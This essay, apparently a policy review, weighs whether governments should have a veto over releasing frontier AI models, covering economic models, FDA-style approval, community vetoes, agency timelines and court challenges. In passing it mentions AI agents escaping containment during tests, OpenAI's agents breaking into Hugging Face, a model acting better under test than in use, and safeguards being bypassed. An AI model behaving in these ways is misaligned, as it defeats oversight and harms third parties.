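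In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. If potential damages are large, adoption should generally be slower when the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax on each sector could correct this. If the government cannot vary taxes by sector, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. These results therefore support a temporary veto over some uses more clearly than a veto over every release.

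Waiting can also help people prepare, even if nobody learns anything new about the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) considers a developer that holds back an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone could download, while selected defenders use it to protect their systems. The chance that they finish in a window of *τ* years is 1 − e<sup>−*μτ*</sup>, where *μ* is the rate at which they finish. If they take six months on average, a six-month window gives them a 63 per cent chance of finishing. The benefit of this head start depends on how soon attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere.

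### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that some harms appear only in real use. In that case, regulators learn nothing by delaying adoption, and faster adoption exposes problems sooner.

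Suppose adoption brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods, does damage *h* in each if the technology is harmful, and reveals any harm after one period of full use. If people can then abandon the technology, they should adopt it fully whenever the chance of harm is below

(1 + *δ*)*b* / (*h* + *δb*),

where *δ* is the value of next period's benefits relative to this period's. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.) With *b* at 10, *h* at 100 and *δ* at 0.9, the limit is about 17 per cent. Without the chance to learn, it would be 10 per cent.

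Gans acknowledges that the case for caution returns if adoption is irreversible. In his model, with the same numbers and a 10 per cent chance of harm, the best first step is then to adopt at about half of full scale.

Supporters of a veto can reply that testers can measure some dangers before a model is released, such as whether it helps to design a virus or break into a network. Testers are much less able to predict its effects on jobs or political debate, and Gans is mainly concerned with harms like these, though he also mentions cybersecurity. This suggests limiting the veto to dangers that tests can find and that release could make permanent.

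How the company releases the model also matters. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot withdraw published weights. Even a successful withdrawal cannot reverse an attack that has already happened. A limited preview is a compromise that lets regulators learn from real use while few people have access.

The best time for a pause is uncertain too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early with pausing it later. Safety researchers may learn more from a stronger model, and lessons from a weaker one may lose value as models advance. But a later pause leaves the earlier stages unprotected. Pausing first is best in the paper's scenario where research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully to later models.

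### Testing to win approval

A veto can make a company test more thoroughly even if the regulator never uses it. Suppose a test costs 3 and has an 80 per cent chance of finding a danger that exists in one model in 20. If a dangerous release would cost the company 50, the test saves the company at most 2 on average, so the company skips the test. If the release would cost society 500, the test is worth up to 20 to society. If the regulator would veto an untested model, the company will pay for the test as long as the launch is profitable enough.

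In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this combination of compulsory testing and a veto "approval regulation", which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines. In Carpenter's earlier mathematical models, and others that followed, approval regulation affects companies in two ways. First, the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Second, a company that will need approval for future products has reason to earn the regulator's trust, since a good reputation can bring faster approvals.

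Drug companies' behaviour after approval fits this theory. The FDA often asks a company to study a drug further once it is on sale. Companies promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises (31 per cent) and submitted another eight studies for review. The regulator has less leverage once the company is earning money from the drug. But some studies may have been slow for other reasons, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the veto.

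A government could instead require tests without a veto. OpenAI proposed this in June 2026, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluating models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model, and that the company could launch it if CAISI missed a deadline. A company that expected bad results would then have reason to answer questions slowly, whereas the same delay would hurt the company if its product had to wait for approval.

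Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators can simply copy the FDA's system. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a user can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. Drug companies must register the drugs they are studying, so regulators know which experiments are under way, but an AI company can test a model privately and not disclose a bad result. Even tests conducted honestly may miss a danger nobody has thought of, and a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. A veto based on such tests would make companies produce more evidence without making it more informative.

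These problems do not rule out approval regulation, and Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI rules first. Large training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could help regulators detect them. If only a few developers can afford frontier models, inspectors will also have fewer companies to watch. But regulators would still need access to developers' test records and have to decide when a modified model needs a new approval.

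### People who bear the risk but are not customers

Customers who distrust a model can refuse to use it, but refusing would not protect people from a pandemic that the model helped to cause. The victims may never have been customers, and they would struggle to sue before the harm occurred. Residents who fought urban freeways faced a similar problem until Congress gave them public hearings.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving affected communities a vote. They are concerned with military and surveillance uses of AI research rather than the public release of frontier models. They argue that ethics statements and risk assessments change little because the people who write them cannot stop a project. Without waiting for a new law, universities, funders and online repositories could create committees with the power to stop projects.

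Their sample university committee has three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five of the eight votes within 30 days of someone raising the case. Any faculty member or outside community representative can start a case. The committee publishes its reasons, the researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews each veto every year.

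The closest precedent is the ethics board that must approve medical research on people. The United States strengthened this requirement after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board can refuse to approve a study or stop one already under way. But it protects only the participants, and the proposal tries to fill this gap by also protecting outsiders whom the results might harm.

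The proposal has some inconsistencies. Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities to lead, yet their sample committee gives community representatives only a quarter of the votes. They also say a veto should not restrict publication, but one of their sample grant conditions requires committee review before research is published. Their mathematical model adds little support. In the model, about 13 per cent of responsibility is enforceable in a chain of six organisations without a veto. With a veto, the figure is 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes it.

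Critics can ask who chose the committee, and whether a government might use it to suppress research it dislikes. Sahoo and colleagues would limit vetoes to specified dangers, appoint members openly for fixed terms and allow appeals. They accept that some risk of abuse would remain, but prefer that to having no effective limit on military uses. They expect reviews to take 30 to 60 days, which is short for a multi-year research project but long for a company racing its competitors.

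It would be harder to choose representatives for the people a frontier model might harm than for the neighbors of a proposed freeway, because the model's risks, such as an engineered virus, could fall on almost anyone. A more modest version of a veto point would let outsiders demand a public hearing but leave the decision to an agency. They could present evidence that the company had missed, but no committee could claim to vote on behalf of the whole public.

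### Rules for a power that already exists

Supporters gained another argument in the summer of 2026. If the executive branch can already keep a model off the market, a law could require it to follow a public procedure and defend its decisions in court.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that secret licensing rules would make political abuses hard to detect. A president could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approve a company in which his family has invested while holding back its rival. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and he says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, and possibly a power for Congress to override it.

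Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out several ways to limit the power. Even if an agency normally had to go to court to block a model, it could act first in an emergency, but the restriction would lapse after a fixed period unless a court upheld it. Under another option, the agency could not rely on its own opinion of the risk. It could act only if:

- the company had not published the required reports or evaluations
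- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's risk assessment or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a company could get a fast court review. Anthropic published the framework two days before the export controls, so these safeguards were not a response to them. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

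A new procedure might not restrain a president who can still use the old methods. He could threaten export controls in private and use the new law only when it suited him. Judges may also hesitate to question a national security claim, especially if the evidence is secret. Congress would therefore have to apply the safeguards to every legal power officials could use to stop a model, as Conner recommends.

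Courts can provide a real check when a company has an order to challenge, as the developers of the suspended offshore wind farms did. A law could also bring informal requests into the open by requiring officials to put any request to delay a model in writing and publish it, with secret details removed.

This argument does not show that the government needs a veto at all. Someone who would not trust any president with this power could accept all of Conner's criticisms and ask Congress to abolish it. Supporters of a legal veto also need to show that some models are dangerous enough to justify it.

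### Vetting that companies can refuse

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the think tank Third Way, argues that the danger is already serious enough for compulsory vetting. Sexton considers catastrophic attacks with AI still theoretical, but he considers the hacking abilities that could make them possible already real. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of only $15 million, and companies can stop cooperating with it at any time.

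Sexton's main example of uneven treatment is the order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The government issued it after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government placed no such order on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton says has similar capabilities. His source for that claim compares the two models' coding, so it does not show that they were equally dangerous. The example is better evidence that the government lacked a consistent process than that it treated two equal risks differently.

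Sexton wants every new frontier model to be independently evaluated before launch, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit. He says he does not want to give the government a standing veto, but he also says that a model that fails its review should not reach the public, so someone would need the power to stop it. He notes that the FRONTIER Act does not require an auditor or official to decide before each launch whether the model is safe enough.

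CAISI could make that decision itself, or the government could license private auditors to make it. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors might be more independent of the White House but too friendly to the companies that pay them. Anthropic suggests paying auditors from a common industry fund, rating their work and randomly assigning the best auditors to companies, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient one.

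Making vetting compulsory would not by itself give CAISI the staff to do it well. An understaffed agency could hold up safe models or approve dangerous ones after a superficial check. Sexton calls for at least $100 million a year. If five companies each released four models a year and CAISI spent its whole budget on vetting them, $100 million would provide $5 million per model, compared with $750,000 under the present budget.

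More money would not immediately solve the scientific problems either. Khan says evaluators have no agreed way to measure the risk that people will lose control of a model, or how far a model can improve itself. A mandatory review could start with dangers that evaluators understand better, such as hacking, and add others as the methods improve. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends this kind of gradual revision as the default for new technologies.

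Khan warns that if Congress displaces state laws before CAISI has working tests and enough staff, the old rules will disappear before the new ones can operate. Congress could avoid that gap by funding CAISI first and leaving the state laws in force until CAISI is ready.

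## What is the case against, and how do supporters reply?

Opponents doubt that more money and staff would make a veto work. Some think nobody can yet judge a model the way the FDA judges a drug, and others expect the agency to be too slow, too easy to avoid or too tempting to misuse.

### Does a frontier model resemble a new drug?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let the FDA combine compulsory testing with a veto. They wrote in 2024, and frontier AI still meets only some of the conditions in late 2026:

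| Condition | New medicines | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A registered molecule | Weak: developers and users keep changing models |
| An identifiable company | The sponsor that applies for approval | Mostly met: few companies lead, but many others adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, counted across many patients | Partly met for hacking, weak for loss of control |
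| Visible testing | Trials of registered drugs | Weak: a company can test in private |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a drug outside the medical system | Partly met: large training runs are hard to hide, but small modifications are easy to hide |

Drug regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule, but an accident with one modified version of an AI model reveals less about the risk from another. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the EU's AI Act already has this problem. It regulates models instead of companies, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

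Drug testers know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability from a trial, but AI testers have no record of past catastrophes to work from. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests with the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not model a severe enough fall in house prices. They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation.

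An AI model can do damage during testing, and a thief can copy its weights, whereas a drug that fails its trials can be stored safely. In the weeks before 24 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so moving the tests from companies to officials would not remove this danger.

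Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible. The American drug law of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not veto new drugs. Officials gained that veto in the 1930s, and after 1962 companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. Clinical trials and statistics improved over the same period, which suggests that a government can start with a limited power and extend it as testing improves. But drug regulators had half a century to learn, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that gradual learning may fail if the worst harms come early and are irreversible.

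### How fast can an agency move?

An American agency that wants to set testing standards normally has to make a rule. Mark and Scher (2025) favour restrictions on dangerous AI, but their *Governing AI R&D* shows how long this can take. The White House has up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House then has up to 90 more days to review the final version. These stages can take 210 to 240 days, and the agency needs further time to draft the rule and answer the comments.

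If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies or people the same questions, it also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days.

Models improve much faster than that. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change four or five times in 210 to 240 days. According to Epoch AI, the top score has also risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is nine to ten points in 210 to 240 days, slightly more than the gap of about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

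This comparison makes rulemaking look more hopeless than it is, because a rule doesn't have to name the leading model. A rule that requires developers to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon applies to each new leading model. The rule becomes outdated when its tests or thresholds do, which can also happen quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

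Mark and Scher want Congress to shorten the procedure by exempting AI rules from much of the usual review. Existing law already lets agencies skip public comment for good cause, but judges read that exception narrowly. During the Covid pandemic, one judge blocked the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because the agency had misused the exception.

With standing powers, officials don't need a new rule each time. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order against a single model. But the first order could last 45 days, nearly as long as the seven weeks a top model typically stays ahead. A developer could therefore lose most of its lead even if the Secretary found no danger. It could still sell the model after a rival overtook it. A shorter limit would reduce this loss but give officials less time to examine the evidence.

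### Can a developer avoid the veto?

Unlike railway promoters, who must deal with the authorities along their route, an AI company can train a model in one country and send the weights to another in seconds.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, sees a basic weakness in proposals to supervise AI companies like banks. Banks accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Koonin adds that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but they cannot tell from outside whether a rented group of computers is forecasting the weather or training a language model with 70 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

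His example is smaller than the models that Congress has in mind. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. With 15 trillion tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model needs

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

about a sixteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Larger training runs are harder to hide from the companies that supply the computers. A developer that moved abroad would probably still want American customers, too, and a law could make it seek approval before selling to them. That would not help if the developer published its weights for anyone to download.

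American officials also have little power over foreign rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the four-month gap continues, a veto on a closed model might keep its abilities out of general circulation for only about that long. The gap in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter, because Epoch AI's index measures general capability.

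Four months could still be useful. In the earlier example, where defenders need six months on average, a four-month head start gives them a 49 per cent chance of finishing in time. A much longer veto would mainly hurt the company it applied to.

Koonin doubts that an international agreement would close the gap, because countries tend to abandon commitments that cost them military or economic power. Carpenter and Ezell offer a more hopeful example. European countries long had looser standards for medicines than the United States, but moved towards the stricter American system. But medicines are a weak precedent for a military technology, because no country gains an advantage over its enemies by approving a drug early.

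A developer can also stay where it is and, if the law restricts only public release, use the model internally to write software or build a stronger successor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a veto over public release would not have prevented the attack. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but officials would first have to know about that use. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for compulsory incident reports and more government visibility into how companies use models internally.

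### Could rivals and campaigners exploit it?

Railway companies used Parliament's procedure against competitors, and AI companies could do the same. The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a report from another company, so developers now know that a complaint can help take a model off the market. A competitor has a reason to complain whether or not the complaint is justified.

Large companies may also benefit from approval costs. If tests and paperwork cost $5 million, they add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but 83 per cent to a $6 million training run. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to struggle with rigorous testing and reporting. Congress could exempt them, but it might then miss a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

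Supporters can answer much of this objection by proposing narrow standing and a single court. If only the government can issue an order, and only the developer can challenge it, a rival can submit evidence but cannot delay a release by suing. The 2026 permitting law similarly limited who could bring a NEPA lawsuit. Sending every case to one court also stops each side from looking for a sympathetic judge.

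Under narrow standing, people at risk could not sue to make a reluctant official act, as Memphis residents did to protect Overton Park. Narrow standing also would not stop an official who wants to help one company or punish another. Winter and Bullock point to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department. They think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But they acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. Supporters therefore need both a law that limits who can ask for an order and courts that can review the order quickly.

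### Will one veto lead to more?

An AI veto could grow through what Astral Codex Ten calls a "one-way ratchet", since politicians have more reason to add veto points than to remove them. After a serious incident, Congress might lower the threshold, add a second agency or let states require their own approvals.

The FRONTIER Act would set no end date for the power to issue orders, though each order would expire. Congress could add an end date, so that supporters would have to win another vote to keep the power. But the power might then lapse at a dangerous moment because Congress was deadlocked over something else.

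Regulators do sometimes relax their demands. In some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most new drugs based on early signs, such as a tumour's growth, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Congress also greatly weakened NEPA in 2026, but only after the law had been in effect for 56 years.

A veto can also delay useful work, because the same model may help a terrorist design a virus and a doctor choose a cancer treatment. Koonin expects doctors, farmers, teachers and many others to oppose long restrictions on AI because they will already be benefiting from it.

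Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a warning because they think regulatory barriers to nuclear plants have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Their estimate assumes that lighter regulation would have led to many more reactors. Ehrlich's figures for the 1970s give some reason to doubt that, since falling demand forecasts and financial problems caused more of the construction delay than government, courts and referendums did.

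The harm done by holding back an AI model depends on what people can use instead. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A 45-day delay would lead to about 1,200 deaths if no other model could do the work, but only about 120 if existing models provided nine-tenths of the benefit. Likewise, if existing models already give an attacker nine-tenths of the help the new one would, holding it back prevents little harm. A veto therefore does the most good and the most harm when a model can do something that no available model can.

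Officials could reduce the harm from delay by restricting only some uses of a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many critical. Giving defenders early access, as Sexton recommends, would let them start repairing such flaws while the public waited. Someone would still have to decide who qualified, and a small hospital might wait longer than a large bank.

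### Would a licensing law survive in court?

American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that require official permission before someone speaks. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a model's answers count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce.

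Their main precedent for software is Daniel Bernstein's 1990s challenge to a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle. He won a ruling that his code was protected speech because he had used it to communicate ideas to other researchers, but the case did not set a binding precedent. Courts have since upheld other software restrictions that targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

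Even if the constitution protects AI models, a licensing system can survive if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to judicial review
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The FRONTIER Act has some of these safeguards but is weak on the fourth, because the Secretary would judge the case for a provisional order and the developer would have to prove a final order unlawful. Anthropic's draft fits that safeguard better because it would make the government persuade a judge first.

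Courts would apply a stricter test if they thought the government was targeting the content of a model's answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely here on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent.

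In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, by contrast, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher think that stricter standard would apply to a ban on publishing AI research, but not to a well-designed licensing system for models. They expect judges to find the danger from biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control of a model, which may seem too abstract.

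Administrative law creates a separate problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance, and that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked it when it tried to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher think no existing law gives an agency clear enough permission to license frontier models. This is a strong objection to creating a licensing system by executive order, but Congress could answer it by passing a law.

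The wording of that act would matter more than it once did, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. A court, rather than the Commerce Secretary, would therefore make the final decision on what "imminent catastrophic risk" means.

### What could governments do instead?

Many critics of a veto support other rules, such as liability, which would let companies release models without waiting but make them pay for any harm. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds a company's assets or the victims cannot show which model an attacker used. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many industries, including medicine, have both liability and approval regulation, so a government does not have to choose between them.

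Koonin would require AI companies to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and accidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He rejects approval before release because it implies a power to stop the release, but he sees merit in letting supervisors require companies to reduce risks. That power would amount to a veto if companies had to comply before releasing a model. Koonin also wants public money for research into how models work and for protecting critical infrastructure, which would help even against models from countries that ignored American rules.

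Winter and Bullock of LawAI recommend a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to act later. They would hire experts, pay for independent testing, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report on their models. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned reporting rule from the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

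Supporters want to wait because governments are bad at predicting technology and early mistakes are hard to reverse. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost immediately. Supporters accept that an agency with more capacity may look for reasons to use it, but think reports, testing and hiring are much harder to abuse than a power to shut down a company.

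Supporters of a veto can agree with nearly all these preparations and still object that they leave out the power to act. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If testers found a serious danger shortly before a launch, officials might have to rely on persuasion or export controls, as they did in the summer of 2026.

Congress could instead create the power now and delay its start. LawAI has proposed an "automatability trigger", under which a safety rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In its example, the Commerce Secretary must first find that a tool can identify the models the rule covers, with error rates of at most 1 per cent and for at most $10,000 per check. This would protect small companies from high costs, but LawAI admits that a Secretary who opposed the rule could delay the finding. A dangerous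 model could also appear before the tool did.

Winter and Bullock suggest more generally that a rule could take effect when a specified event occurs. For a veto, that event could be a model's success in an agreed test of hacking or weapons design. Congress could then settle the procedure and the company's right to appeal before anyone knew whose model would trigger the veto first. But the trigger would work only if companies had to run the test before release, or let someone else run it.
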